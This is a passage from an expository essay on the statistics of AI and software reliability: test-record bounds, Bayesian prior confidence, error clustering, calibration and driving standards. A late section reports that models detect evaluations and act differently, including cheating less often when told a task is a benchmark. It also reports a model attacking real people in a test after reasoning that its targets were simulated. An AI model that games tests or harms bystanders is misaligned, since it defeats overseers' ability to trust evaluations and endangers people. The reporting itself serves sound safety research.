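| 1 | 4.7/*n* | 47,000 |
| 2 | 6.3/*n* | 63,000 |
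| 5 | 10.5/*n* | 105,000 |
| 10 | 17.0/*n* | 170,000 |

The tester should choose the number of demands in advance. Someone who extends the test after every failure gives a bad component several chances to pass, so the risk of accepting it rises above 5%.

By this standard, few individual experts have a record that proves much about their failure rate. Suppose a train driver meets one red signal an hour, works 1,500 hours a year and retires after 30 years without passing a signal at red. Those 45,000 clean approaches support a claim of at most one failure in 15,000. The average for British drivers is about one in 43,000, so even a perfect career would not prove that the driver was as good as average. Railways trust drivers anyway, partly because of training and examinations and partly because drivers resemble one another, which makes the whole profession's record evidence about each driver.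 Copies of an AI component resemble one another much more closely. If 1,000 trains ran the same software, they would collect 45,000 approaches in 45 hours, but those approaches would cover only one week's weather.

### Targets that testing cannot reach

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, did this calculation for self-driving cars. According to Strigini (2021), they found the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show with 95% confidence that they cause no more than about one death per 100 million miles, roughly the American rate. (Three divided by 275 million is 1.09 per 100 million.) A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Showing one-tenth of that death rate would take the same fleet 125 years.

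Demonstrating a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, the target for catastrophic failures in aircraft, would require three billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years for a single copy. Bloomfield and Rushby give about 115,000 years because they start from one billion hours. Even one billion hours would take more than a century with 1,000 copies being tested at once.

One billion clean hours would justify less than it seems to. If an analyst has no other information and starts by treating all values of *p* as equally likely, the chance of *m* more demands without a failure after *n* clean ones is

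(*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1)

A system that has run for *n* hours without failing has only about even odds of running for another *n* hours without failing. To be 95% sure of one more year without a failure, the analyst would need a record of about 19 years without one. Bloomfield and Rushby take the even-odds rule from Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). Littlewood and Strigini called a requirement "ultra-high" if a system could fall short of it and still pass any test that people could practically run.

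Butler and Finelli of NASA reached the same conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They calculated how long testers would have to wait, on average, to see one failure of a system with a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour mission. The wait was 1.14 million years with one copy on test and 114 years with 10,000 copies. A trustworthy estimate of the failure rate would take even longer, because one failure is very little to base it on.

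Butler and Finelli's figures depend on how often the system has to act. A flight controller handles at least ten inputs a second, so it has at least 360,000 chances to fail in a ten-hour mission. If a system handled only one input a day and testers could try one every tenth of a second, testing would take only 1.3 years. The image-reading model is closer to this second case. At ten scans a second, a computer could run 30,000 scans in 50 minutes. Finding scans with confirmed diagnoses is harder. To show that the model misses at most one cancer in 1,000, the hospital has to test it on about 3,000 confirmed cancers without a miss. If 1% of patients have cancer, the hospital has to follow up about 300,000 people to find that many.

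Western civil aviation regulators ask for evidence that developers followed rigorous practices, rather than statistical proof that the software meets its failure-rate target. The UK's nuclear regulator asks for both good development practice and independent checks that include statistical testing, but the systems it applies this to usually have more modest targets because other layers of protection back them up.

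### How prior confidence changes the sum

Engineers usually know something about a system before they test it, and that knowledge can make a short test much more informative. It has to include their doubts. Strigini (2025) gives the example of an analyst who is 90% sure that a system fails once in ten million missions, but thinks there is a 10% chance that the analysis is wrong and the rate is one in 100. The overall chance of failure is then

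0.9 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.1 × 10⁻² ≈ 10⁻³

Nearly all of the risk comes from the 10% doubt, so halving the doubt would nearly halve the risk, while making the main claim a thousand times stronger would barely change it.

Conservative Bayesian inference is a way of combining such beliefs with a test record. In ordinary Bayesian inference, an analyst has to say how likely every possible failure rate is before the test, and few experts can justify so much detail. The conservative method asks for only one or two beliefs and then assumes the worst about everything else. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues work through a case that goes as follows:

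1. An expert is 99% confident that a component fails at most once in 2,000 demands, a probability of 0.0005.
2. The analyst assumes the worst that fits this belief. If the expert is right, the component fails exactly once in 2,000 demands, and if the expert is wrong, it fails every time. The chance of failure on the next demand is 0.99 × 0.0005 + 0.01 × 1, or about 0.0105.
3. The component handles 50 demands without a failure, so it can't be one that fails every time. The worst remaining possibility is a component that fails about once in 50 demands. A less reliable one would probably have failed already, and a more reliable one would do less harm.
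4. The bad component had about a 36% chance of passing the 50 demands, and the good one about 98%. By Bayes' rule, the doubt shrinks from 1% to about 0.4%, and the chance of failure on the next demand falls to about 0.00057.

The 50 demands cut the worst-case estimate by a factor of 18. With no prior knowledge, the formula for clean records would put the chance of failure on the next demand at about 2%, which is 34 times the reduced estimate.

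The method can't turn a modest belief into a strong one. The estimate in this example never falls below 0.0005, however many demands the component handles without failure, because the expert expressed no belief about lower rates. The estimate can fall further if the expert also gives some probability that the component has no faults. That may be reasonable for a short program that engineers have formally verified.

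Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, report that prior confidence can reduce the clean record self-driving cars need from 275 million miles to 69 million. This requires 90% confidence, before any driving, that the cars are 100 times as safe as the target. To reach 95% confidence, the odds of 9 to 1 must rise to 19 to 1, so a clean record must be about 2.1 times as likely for the safe cars as for cars that just miss the target. Over 69 million miles, the chance of a clean record is 99% for the safe cars and about 47% for the others, which matches that ratio.

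But the test is weak, because an inadequate car would pass it almost half the time. Nearly all the confidence comes from the initial 90% belief, which concerns a rate of about one death in ten billion miles. The 69 million miles should not reassure anyone who doubts that belief.

At the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain, engineers resolved a similar difficulty by lowering the reliability target. The software that shuts down the reactor was supposed to fail at most once in 10,000 demands, and in the early 1990s experts could not agree that the evidence supported this. A review of the whole plant found that one failure in 1,000 would be acceptable, partly because the plant could rely more on a simpler hardware system. A few thousand tests were enough to check the lower target, and later testing supported it with high confidence. The same approach could work for an AI component with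 a good guard.

### Earning a longer period of service

Regulators may only need to know whether a system is likely to operate for the next year without failing, rather than its failure rate over its whole lifetime. Bootstrapping uses safe operation so far to justify a further, usually longer, period of operation, and then repeats the step.

Suppose a regulator is 92% confident that a fleet of shuttles has no dangerous design faults, and the fleet then runs for a year without a mishap. To find the chance of five more safe years, the analyst again looks for the worst case. A fault that causes frequent mishaps would have shown itself by now, and a very rare one would probably stay hidden for five more years. The worst fault has about a 70% chance of staying hidden for one year, and so about a 12% chance of staying hidden for six. The chance of five more safe years is at least

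(0.92 + 0.08 × 0.12)/(0.92 + 0.08 × 0.70) ≈ 95%

Without the prior confidence, the chance would be only about one in six. Bloomfield and Rushby use a similar calculation in which *n* failure-free hours support another 10*n*. An aircraft type may need a billion safe hours over its lifetime, but perhaps only 100,000 in its first year, when few are flying. With strong prior confidence, 10,000 hours of testing could justify that first year, and the first year's flying would help justify the second.

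A growing fleet gets through the operating hours that its safety record supports more quickly. In the shuttle example, one year of safe operation supports five more if the fleet stays the same size, but only about a year and a half if the operator keeps adding vehicles at a steady rate. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini describe a trial in which five vehicles run for two years and the manufacturer then starts delivering ten more a month. The period that the record supports drops to about ten months. If the manufacturer instead delivers three a month for the first year and ten a month after that, the period never drops below 15 months. A regulator could use such figures to decide how fast a company may expand its fleet.

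The simple version of the method stops working after a mishap, because one mishap proves that the system has a fault. Bishop and colleagues think this is reasonable early on. If a car is supposed to have fewer than one serious accident in 100 million kilometres, an accident within the first 100,000 is a strong warning. Later it becomes unreasonable, since even an acceptably safe fleet will have accidents if it drives far enough.

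Philip Koopman, a specialist in the safety of self-driving cars, objects that bootstrapping exposes early users to more risk than later ones. Suppose a regulator always accepts a 5% chance of an accident across the whole fleet in the coming year. With ten cars on the road, that allows an average risk of one in 200 per car, but with 1,000 cars it allows only one in 20,000. Early users may therefore face a hundred times the risk of later ones. Koopman also rejects bootstrapping that relies only on tests and accumulated experience, though according to Bloomfield and Rushby he accepts it when there is justified confidence at the start.

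Bloomfield and Rushby reply that the practice is ethical because the estimated risk is tolerable from the start, and experience then shows that it is even lower. This answers the objection if the regulator limits the risk to each person as well as the chance of an accident somewhere in the fleet. A 5% chance of any accident does not by itself limit the risk to each person. The reply also depends on the prior confidence being sound. If it isn't, the people exposed early bear the consequences, and some of them, such as pedestrians near a test car, never agreed to take part.

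### Where prior confidence could come from

For conventional software, prior confidence comes from knowing how the developers specified, built and checked it, but even this knowledge can mislead. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, cite the Boeing 737 MAX as a reminder that careful assessments before service may be wrong. Their 2022 paper mentions early Space Shuttle software that had a one in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly.

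The evidence for learned components is much weaker. Bloomfield and Rushby say that random testing, robustness checks and attempts to provoke bad behaviour "deliver very low confidence" in these components. They add that more effort with the same methods won't make an everyday system reliable enough for critical use.

The belief that a component may be free of faults is especially hard to defend. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) instead assumes that every classifier has some minimum error rate, citing a comparison of 16 pedestrian detectors on six datasets in which errors persisted. This assumption is realistic, but it rules out the simple version of bootstrapping, in which confidence rests on the chance that the component has no faults.

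One alternative is to believe that the failure rate is very low but not zero. In an example from Bishop and colleagues' 2022 paper, a decision-maker is 80% confident that a self-driving car has at most one accident in 100 million kilometres. If 90% confidence that a trial will be accident-free is enough, a month without an accident in one car justifies a month with three cars. This reasoning works for about the first million kilometres, over which a car with the assumed accident rate has only a 1% chance of an accident. After that, the decision-maker needs other evidence that the rate is even lower, such as more simulated driving.

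The 80% would need its own justification. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) proposes combining two kinds of evidence about a learned classifier: how often each kind of input will occur in use, and how reliably the classifier stays correct when testers slightly alter an input. An image with a known answer can then serve as evidence about the many images close to it. But it reveals little about kinds of images that nobody sampled, which prior confidence would most need to cover.

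Salako and Muhammad suggest asking experts to turn test results, robustness analyses and experience with similar systems into a probability. They acknowledge that this evidence need not lead to a single correct figure, and recommend checking whether a different figure would change the conclusion. For a target failure rate of one in 1,000, the choice of figure may hardly matter, because testing can supply most of the confidence. For one in a billion, the expert's figure would determine the result, and no one has yet shown how to justify such a figure for a learned component.

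The guard may be a better source of prior confidence. Bishop and colleagues think that in a simple environment, such as a mine or a factory, a mechanism that brakes for fixed obstacles could be simple enough to have a good chance of being free of dangerous faults. The argument then applies to the whole vehicle without requiring any strong belief about its learned parts. They do not think this would work for cars sold to the public, which meet dangers too varied for such a simple mechanism.

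### What the count takes for granted

All of these calculations assume that the test demands resemble the demands in service. Suppose the pedestrian detector handles 30,000 test demands without a failure, but only 300 of them are at night. The night record supports a bound of only one in 100. If 10% of demands in service are at night, the two records together support an overall bound of only about one in 900, 11 times the one in 10,000 that the total seemed to support.

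*CUBICS* (2026) addresses this by estimating a separate failure probability for each kind of driving situation and updating it as evidence comes in. Most records are thin once they are divided this way. If 30,000 demands are split equally among 100 situations, each situation has only 300, which gives a bound of one in 100 on its failure probability.

The demands must also be independent. If a camera takes ten pictures a second and each pedestrian is in view for three seconds, 30,000 pictures show only 1,000 pedestrians. A detector that recognises someone in one picture will probably recognise them in the next, so the tester should count pedestrians rather than pictures. That raises the upper bound on the failure rate from one in 10,000 to about one in 330.

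Salako and Muhammad calculated the worst-case confidence for an assessor who is not sure that the demands are independent. This confidence rises at first with each clean demand, as usual, but eventually falls and approaches zero as the record gets longer. It falls because even an unreliable component can have a very long clean run if conditions happen to stay easy. A longer record from the same quiet roads may therefore be worth less than a shorter, more varied one.

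Somebody also has to score each output correctly. If a hospital checks the image-reading model against radiologists who miss the same faint tumours, the test will count those misses as correct answers, and a larger test won't reveal the mistake. Scoring a guard is even harder. If a guard brakes and no crash follows, that doesn't show the braking was necessary. Salako and Muhammad explain that engineers have to reconstruct what would have happened without the braking, and that the answer depends on how well they model the other road users.

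A record should also show what kind of failure occurred, because leaving this out can make a calculation too optimistic even when every other step is cautious. Salako and Muhammad consider a classifier that warns of unsafe driving conditions and can fail either by missing a danger or by raising a false alarm. It completes about 900 billion classifications and then fails once. To regain 95% confidence, an assessor who knows which kind of failure it was would need about ten trillion more clean classifications, compared with roughly ten billion for one who doesn't. The requirement is higher because a good classifier might almost never make that particular kind of mistake, so even one is strong evidence that the classifier is bad.

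### What an update does to the record

A record is evidence only about the version that produced it, so strictly, the count of failure-free demands restarts at zero after an update. Salako and Muhammad therefore limit their results to the time between significant updates or changes in the environment.

This restriction is severe for products that change often. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour covers 420,000 miles a week. If the manufacturer updates the software every week, even a week without a fatality can't show that a version's fatality rate is below about one in 140,000 miles. Showing that a version meets Kalra and Paddock's target would take about 650 times as many miles.

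Throwing away the old record seems wasteful if the update was small. Bishop and colleagues point out that engineers could safely keep it if they could show that the update had made the system no less safe. The old record would then understate the new version's safety, if anything. But any doubt about this has a large effect. Suppose the old version failed once in 10,000 demands, and there is a one in 20 chance that the update raised this to one in 100. The expected failure rate is then

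0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0006

or six times the old rate.

After an update, engineers can recover some of the evidence by running the new version on recorded demands. A hospital can run an updated image-reading model on all of last year's scans in one night, whereas a retrained radiologist who reread her scans from last year would remember some of them. The model's results are also suspect if its developers trained it on those scans, so the hospital has to keep some scans from the vendor. Replay works less well for components that choose actions. If the new version of a driving system would have braked earlier, the recording doesn't show how other drivers would have responded.

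The conditions a component operates in can change even if the component doesn't. A hospital may buy a new scanner, or a city may fill with electric scooters. Bishop and colleagues warn against using summer driving to predict performance in winter. They also note that a single test vehicle can't sample all the regions where a future fleet will operate. Unlike updates to the component, these changes aren't scheduled, so operators have to watch for them.

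### Common faults and rare ones

Two systems with the same record can have very different prospects. Koopman compares a car that has 100 common faults with one that has 100,000 rare faults. Suppose each common fault causes a failure once in a million miles on average, and each rare fault once in a billion. Both cars then average one failure every 10,000 miles, so counting their failures can't distinguish them.

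The difference appears when engineers start making repairs. Suppose they completely remove each fault the first time it causes a failure.

| Miles driven | Average distance between failures, 100 common faults | Average distance between failures, 100,000 rare faults |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 miles | 10,000 miles |
| 1 million | about 27,000 miles | about 10,010 miles |
| 10 million | most likely no faults left | about 10,100 miles |

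After ten million miles, the engineers have probably fixed every fault in the car with common faults. They have fixed about 1,000 faults in the other car, ten times as many, but this has made it only 1% better. If a company reported the number of faults fixed, the worse car would look more successful.

Butler and Finelli found a similar obstacle in conventional software. In one experimental program, removing six bugs cut the failure probability from 98% per input to less than 0.1%. Extending that trend, they calculated that the program would need 23 repairs to reach the aviation target. Testers would have to wait about 340,000 years for the last of those bugs to appear, because each remaining bug is rarer than the ones before it.

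Engineers can tell which kind of car they have by logging the cause of each failure. In a million miles without repairs, each car would fail about 100 times. About 37 of those failures would be repeats of earlier ones in the car with 100 common faults, while nearly every failure would have a new cause in the car with 100,000 rare faults. Engineers can also use the number of faults that have appeared exactly once to estimate how many failures to expect after repairing every fault seen so far. The first car would have about 37 such faults, so they should expect about 37 failures in the next million miles. For the second car, they should expect almost 100.

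Both the repairs and the log are less dependable for learned components. Bishop and colleagues warn that attempts to fix a machine-learning system may move its failure rate up and down without lasting improvement. It is also unclear when two failures share a cause. If a detector misses a wheelchair user at dusk and a cyclist at dawn, one engineer may record two examples of poor performance in low light, while another records two unrelated faults. The first engineer will find many repeats and conclude that few faults remain, while the second will conclude from the same failures that most faults are still to come.

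## Why equal accuracy does not warrant equal trust

Suppose a hospital pharmacist and an AI component each set doses for 10,000 patients, and each gets 2% of them wrong. The pharmacist's 200 mistakes fall on all kinds of patients. In 190 cases the dose is slightly off and the patient needs an extra blood test, and in ten it is dangerous and the patient spends days in intensive care. The AI component makes 40 slight mistakes and 160 dangerous ones. All the dangerous ones are overdoses for patients with failing kidneys, who clear drugs slowly, and the hospital has only 250 such patients.

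Counting the blood test as one unit of harm and the intensive care as 100 gives these totals:

| | Pharmacist | AI component |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong doses | 200 | 200 |
| Harm from slight mistakes | 190 × 1 = 190 | 40 × 1 = 40 |
| Harm from dangerous mistakes | 10 × 100 = 1,000 | 160 × 100 = 16,000 |
| Expected harm per patient | 0.12 | 1.60 |

The component does about 13 times as much harm as an equally accurate one. A patient with failing kidneys has a 64% chance of an overdose, and after one overdose, a repeat prescription would probably cause another.

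But the hospital can also use the clustering to reduce harm. Among the other 9,750 patients, the component makes only 40 mistakes, about a fifth as many as the pharmacist would make, and all are slight. If the hospital notices the pattern and has the pharmacist set doses for the 250 kidney patients, she will make about five mistakes, of which an average of 0.25 will be dangerous. The total expected harm then falls to about 70 units, compared with 1,190 if she set every dose. So the component could be much worse or much better than the pharmacist, depending on what the hospital knows about its errors.

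A single accuracy figure does not show how severe a component's errors are or whether they cluster. It also does not show whether the component handles a case consistently when it is repeated or reworded, how it behaves outside its operating domain, or whether it gives any sign that it may be wrong. Most recent measurements of these properties come from general-purpose language models and from agents, which are models that carry out tasks using software tools. These measurements are only indirect evidence about a pedestrian detector or a dose calculator.

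### How bad the errors are, and where they fall

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. In one set of tasks, agents handled simulated customer service and could change bookings and issue refunds. The newest models broke the rules much less often than older ones, and most violations were of low or moderate severity. The most common violations were wrong charges and refunds.

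Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an agent that behaved safely 99% of the time and caused a catastrophe the other 1% could still get a good average. Their separate safety score multiplies the chance of a violation by its average severity, counting a low-severity violation as 0.25, a medium one as 0.5 and a high one as 1. This structure is right, but a high-severity violation counts only four times as much as a low-severity one. If the hospital used 0.25 for a slight mistake and 1 for a dangerous one, the AI component would look only three times as harmful as the pharmacist, not 13 times. The weights matter because, as *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) points out, most agent failures are harmless and a few are catastrophic.

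The best recent evidence that errors cluster comes from a benchmark of 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) put these questions to 18 models and traced 73% of the wrong answers to visual perception. Different models often failed on the same question. In one group of four closely related spatial puzzles, 15 of the 18 models failed the same one. The models failed that puzzle in 78 of 108 tries and the other three in a combined 11 of 324.

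People did worst on mathematical and rule-following tasks and best on visual ones, while the models did the reverse. A supervisor who double-checks only cases that look hard to people may therefore be checking the ones the model is most likely to get right.

### The same case again

Kelly and colleagues arranged their questions in 136 groups of four. Each group had an original question and three variants with different names, word order or picture details. Every model answered each question six times, and they used these answers to estimate how often a model would get all 16 answers right if it answered each of the four versions four times. The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries but averaged 86% on this stricter measure. The best of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92%.

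Some drop in accuracy is inevitable when a model must be right on all 16 tries, because each try is another chance to fail. If every try had an independent 3% chance of failure, a model would get all 16 right only 61% of the time (0.97¹⁶). The actual figure is higher because the failures are concentrated on particular questions. In an extreme case, GPT-6.2 Astra was right on 97.8% of single tries and had a 97.9% chance of at least one right answer in four tries, so asking again hardly ever corrected a wrong answer. Repetition is therefore almost useless as a check on this model, whereas a pharmacist who has misread a number will often get it right on a second look.

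Rewording the question is probably a better check. A model that failed one version of a question was only slightly more likely than usual to fail the others. When any of the 12 best models failed at least one version of a question, it usually failed only one.

The benchmark doesn't show that people are more consistent than models. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had failed during development, which makes the models look worse than they would on everyday questions. Working without tools, the people got 90.8% of the original questions right, and they answered each one only once. If their errors were independent, a person with that score would get 16 answers in a row right only about one time in five.

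Rabanser and colleagues measured consistency by having agents do each task five times. If an agent succeeds in a share *p* of its attempts, its score for that task is

(2*p* − 1)²

A consistency score measures how well an agent's past attempts at a task predict its next one. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, one that succeeds four times out of five scores 0.36, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. The score is useful to a designer, who can route tasks the agent always fails to somebody else but can't do much about tasks it fails at random.

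All the models in the study showed only modest consistency, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Overall reliability, which also covers robustness and predictability, rose only slightly over 24 months of releases, with moderate gains in customer service and hardly any on general assistant tasks. The customer service result is based on only 26 tasks, and newer models have since surpassed the newest ones in the study. In the benchmark by Kelly and colleagues, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 got all 16 answers right about 50% of the time, and its successor, Fable 5.2, did so about 74% of the time.

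### Unfamiliar conditions

A component may also face conditions outside its operating domain. Rabanser and colleagues simulated some of these by making the agents' tools fail at random 20% of the time and by changing the format of dates and other data. Most models coped well, though some had more trouble when the instructions were merely reworded. Rabanser and colleagues caution that they tested only some of the changes an agent would meet in practice, so the good results don't show how agents would handle the rest.

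A more worrying kind of failure is an ordinary answer to an unusual case. In about 8% of the wrong answers that Kelly and colleagues examined, the model had solved a familiar version of the problem or accepted a false assumption. For example, it might give the textbook answer to a well-known riddle after somebody had changed the key condition. The AI component in the hospital makes much the same mistake when it gives a kidney patient a normal dose. The dose doesn't look odd, so a nurse who sees only the output has no reason to question it.

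People also answer questions that rest on false premises. When Kelly and colleagues asked four people about a treaty from an event that had never happened, three named a real treaty. A hospital can't count on either a pharmacist or an AI component to notice every unusual case, but it can use a simple program to block any prescription for a patient with an abnormal kidney test until someone reviews the prescription.

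### Knowing when to hand over

A component is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, as with the experts in Cooke's method. It abstains when it declines to answer and passes the case to someone else. Good calibration alone does not make abstention useful.

Two hypothetical dosing components each make 200 mistakes in 10,000 cases. Component A outputs 98% confidence every time. Component B outputs 99.8% confidence in 9,000 cases and 81.8% in the other 1,000. Both are perfectly calibrated. The hospital's pharmacist has time to take over 1,000 cases, and she gets 2% of them wrong.

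| | Component A | Component B |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes in the 9,000 cases it keeps | 180 | 18 |
| Pharmacist's mistakes in the 1,000 cases she takes over | 20 | 20 |
| Total | 200 | 38 |

Component A gives the hospital no way to choose which cases to hand over, so the pharmacist's work does not help. Component B identifies the cases where she can help. If those cases are hard for her too and she gets 10% of them wrong, total errors come to 118, still far below 200.

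Component B has good discrimination, meaning its confidence is usually higher when it is right than when it is wrong. Rabanser and colleagues measure this by pairing every success with every failure and calculating the share of pairs in which the success had the higher confidence. If ties count as half, component A scores 50%, the same as guessing, and component B scores about 91%.

Suppose a component C sorts the cases exactly as B does but states 99.9% and 99% confidence. A rule that hands over every case below 95% confidence would then hand over none. Once the hospital has enough records, it can correct this by treating C's "99%" as 81.8%. This kind of correction cannot help component A. For a hospital with good records, discrimination therefore matters more than calibration.

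This makes the findings of Rabanser and colleagues less reassuring. Calibration had improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination had generally improved on customer service tasks but not on general assistant tasks, where some of the newest models were worse than older ones. The agents rated their own confidence after finishing each task, and measuring confidence another way might give different results.

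How confident a component should be before it acts depends on how bad a mistake would be. If a mistake would be 100 times as bad as the burden of having the pharmacist check and prevent it, the component should hand over every case in which the chance of that mistake is above 1%, including cases in which it is 98% confident.

Language models rarely abstain when they should. In the benchmark by Kelly and colleagues, the models declined to give a definite answer in only 4% of their wrong responses. Anthropic's models expressed some doubt on 39% of the questions they failed, Google's on 14% and OpenAI's on 7%. These figures don't show whether doubt is a useful warning, because Kelly and colleagues did not count how often the models expressed doubt when they answered correctly.

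The detector in a moving car can abstain only by making the car slow down or keep its distance, and this has the same drawbacks as a guard's false alarms.

### What a licensing test takes for granted

A learner who completes 300 manoeuvres in a driving test without a serious mistake has shown very little statistically. The formula for clean records supports a claim of at most one failure in 100, which would be a terrible rate for a driver. The examiner can still reasonably grant a licence, because the test is only part of the argument. The rest consists of things the examiner assumes about people:

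1. Passing takes a general skill, since nobody can memorise every situation on the road.
2. A person who can do the hard parts can do the easy ones, so there is no need to test whether the learner can tell a child from a postbox.
3. The learner knows how the everyday world works, for example that a child may run after a ball.
4. The learner will drive next month much as they did today.
5. The learner will usually notice when a situation is beyond them, and slow down.
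6. The learner can't fake the skill for the examiner, although they may take more care than usual.

Together these assumptions let the examiner infer from a small sample of driving that the learner can handle a far wider range of situations. None of them holds for everyone, but centuries of experience with people support them.

Some invented numbers show how much a driving test depends on assumptions about learners. Suppose 70% of learners are competent and make a serious mistake once in 10,000 manoeuvres, while 30% are poor and make one in 50. A competent learner has a 97% chance of completing 300 manoeuvres without a serious mistake, and a poor one has about a 0.2% chance. Only about one in 1,000 of those who pass will be poor drivers. A short test is enough because the examiner knows that learners come in roughly these two kinds.

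An examiner testing an AI component also has to consider that it may be flawless in the test conditions and dangerous elsewhere. Suppose that before the test there is a 65% chance that the component is competent, a 25% chance that it is poor and a 10% chance that it is good only in the test conditions. A clean test raises that last chance to about 14%, because nearly all poor components would have failed, while any component that is good only in the test conditions would have passed. Making the test ten times as long would not help unless the new manoeuvres covered different conditions.

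Several of the examiner's assumptions are false or less reliable for AI components. A component can pass without having a general skill, as the image-reading model did. The evidence from Kelly and colleagues also undermines the assumption that whoever can do the hard tasks can do the easy ones. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. Counting objects was easy for people but among the models' weakest subjects. Questions that all four people had solved were no easier for the models than questions that only three had solved. An examiner who skips the easy questions to save time may therefore omit the ones the component would fail.

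Some AI components, such as large language models, have a great deal of everyday knowledge, while others, such as pedestrian detectors, have almost none. Testers have to measure how well a component's confidence separates its correct outputs from its errors, because this determines whether it can detect when it is likely to be wrong. Of the assumptions behind trusting a person, only stability can hold better for an AI component, at least until its next update.

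### When a model suspects a test

The assumption that a model can't fake the skill being tested has recently become harder to defend for the most capable models. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) presents results from tests of new models by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). In one test before the release of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered in 96% of runs whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026).

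A model can consider that it is being tested without acting any differently, but there is some evidence that this awareness does affect behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's own analysis of one model's internal states, which linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts. The figure for an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 36%. As cheema points out, Anthropic says little about whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

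A small experiment suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that invited cheating. The model took a shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions began with a line identifying the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made little difference for Fable 5.1 (57% and 53%). The experiment used a single task, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

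Safety tests can also understate how well a model behaves in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models responded to warnings and restrictions in safety tests and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it the test's purpose made a large difference, and a wrong description of that purpose shifted the results in the opposite direction from a correct one. A model's behavior may therefore depend more on its assumptions about what the testers want than on whether it has detected the test.

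For a safety case, this weakens the link between test results and behaviour in service. Bloomfield and Rushby require testers to draw test demands at random from real use, but even a perfect sample can mislead if the model reacts to signs that it is being tested. If the model fails five times as often when it doesn't identify a situation as a test, roughly the ratio in peralice's experiment, a claim of at most one failure in 10,000 weakens to one in 2,000. Nobody knows the right ratio for a new model or a different task, so engineers can't simply correct for it, but they can compare test results with records from service, as OpenAI has begun to do.

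Bad behaviour in a test should count against a model. During an AISI cybersecurity test in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. They recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence even when the model describes the situation as a simulation in its reasoning. A model that wrongly concludes in a test that nobody can get hurt could make the same mistake once deployed.

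This applies to models that can read instructions and reason about their situation. A pedestrian detector that labels one image at a time has no comparable way to infer that it is being tested, although it may still do better on simulated images than on real ones.

### What machines make easier

Equal accuracy can also hide advantages of the AI component. The pharmacist's 2% is an average, and she might get 1.5% of doses wrong during the day and 4% at night, when she handles a fifth of her cases. Fatigue doesn't affect the component, so a patient admitted at four in the morning faces the same risk as one admitted at noon. This holds less strictly for language models on shared servers. Rabanser and colleagues turned off deliberate randomness where the models allowed it, but they list server load among the remaining reasons a model's output can vary.

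Some models can also become more consistent by reasoning more before they answer. When Kelly and colleagues raised the reasoning setting on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high, the share of question groups with all 16 answers right rose from 63% to 80%. Most of the gain came from mathematical and rule-following tasks, where the share rose by 42 percentage points. It rose by only three points on visual tasks, so extra reasoning may do little for components that monitor roads or analyze scans.

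The component's greatest advantage over a pharmacist is that the hospital can test it on old prescriptions in bulk. Even 200 random prescriptions would be expected to include about three dangerous overdoses, all for kidney patients, and a careful reviewer might notice what they had in common. The hospital could then check that suspicion on 1,000 invented kidney patients and test the corrected version on the same patients the next day. No pharmacist could be tested on that many cases, and correcting one pharmacist's mistake does not stop her colleagues from making it.

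Extensive testing can replace some of the assumptions an examiner makes about a person. Testers don't have to assume that the component can handle easy cases, because they can test it on thousands of them. But they can invent patients only with conditions they have thought of, and random sampling tends to miss rare ones. If the component overdosed patients with an enzyme deficiency that affects one person in 50,000, a random sample of 10,000 prescriptions for different patients would have about an 82% chance of including none of them.

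## Human performance as the standard for self-driving cars

British law and a new United Nations regulation both compare self-driving cars with human drivers. Whether a car is "as good as a human" depends on which drivers it has to match. A hospital can compare a dosing component with the pharmacist it would otherwise use, but a self-driving car replaces many different drivers, including drunk drivers and people with decades of clean driving.

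### Which human driver

Researchers usually start by comparing self-driving cars with the average driver, because they can calculate an average crash rate by dividing total crashes by total miles driven. Britain's Department for Transport, in *Automated vehicles* (2026), points out that this average includes people who are impaired, distracted or intoxicated. A self-driving car could crash less often than this average and still drive worse than most people do when sober.

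A second possible standard is a sober, attentive driver. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, compares its software's ability to avoid collisions with that of a model of such a driver. But nobody records how many miles people drive while sober and attentive, so it is hard to calculate their crash rate.

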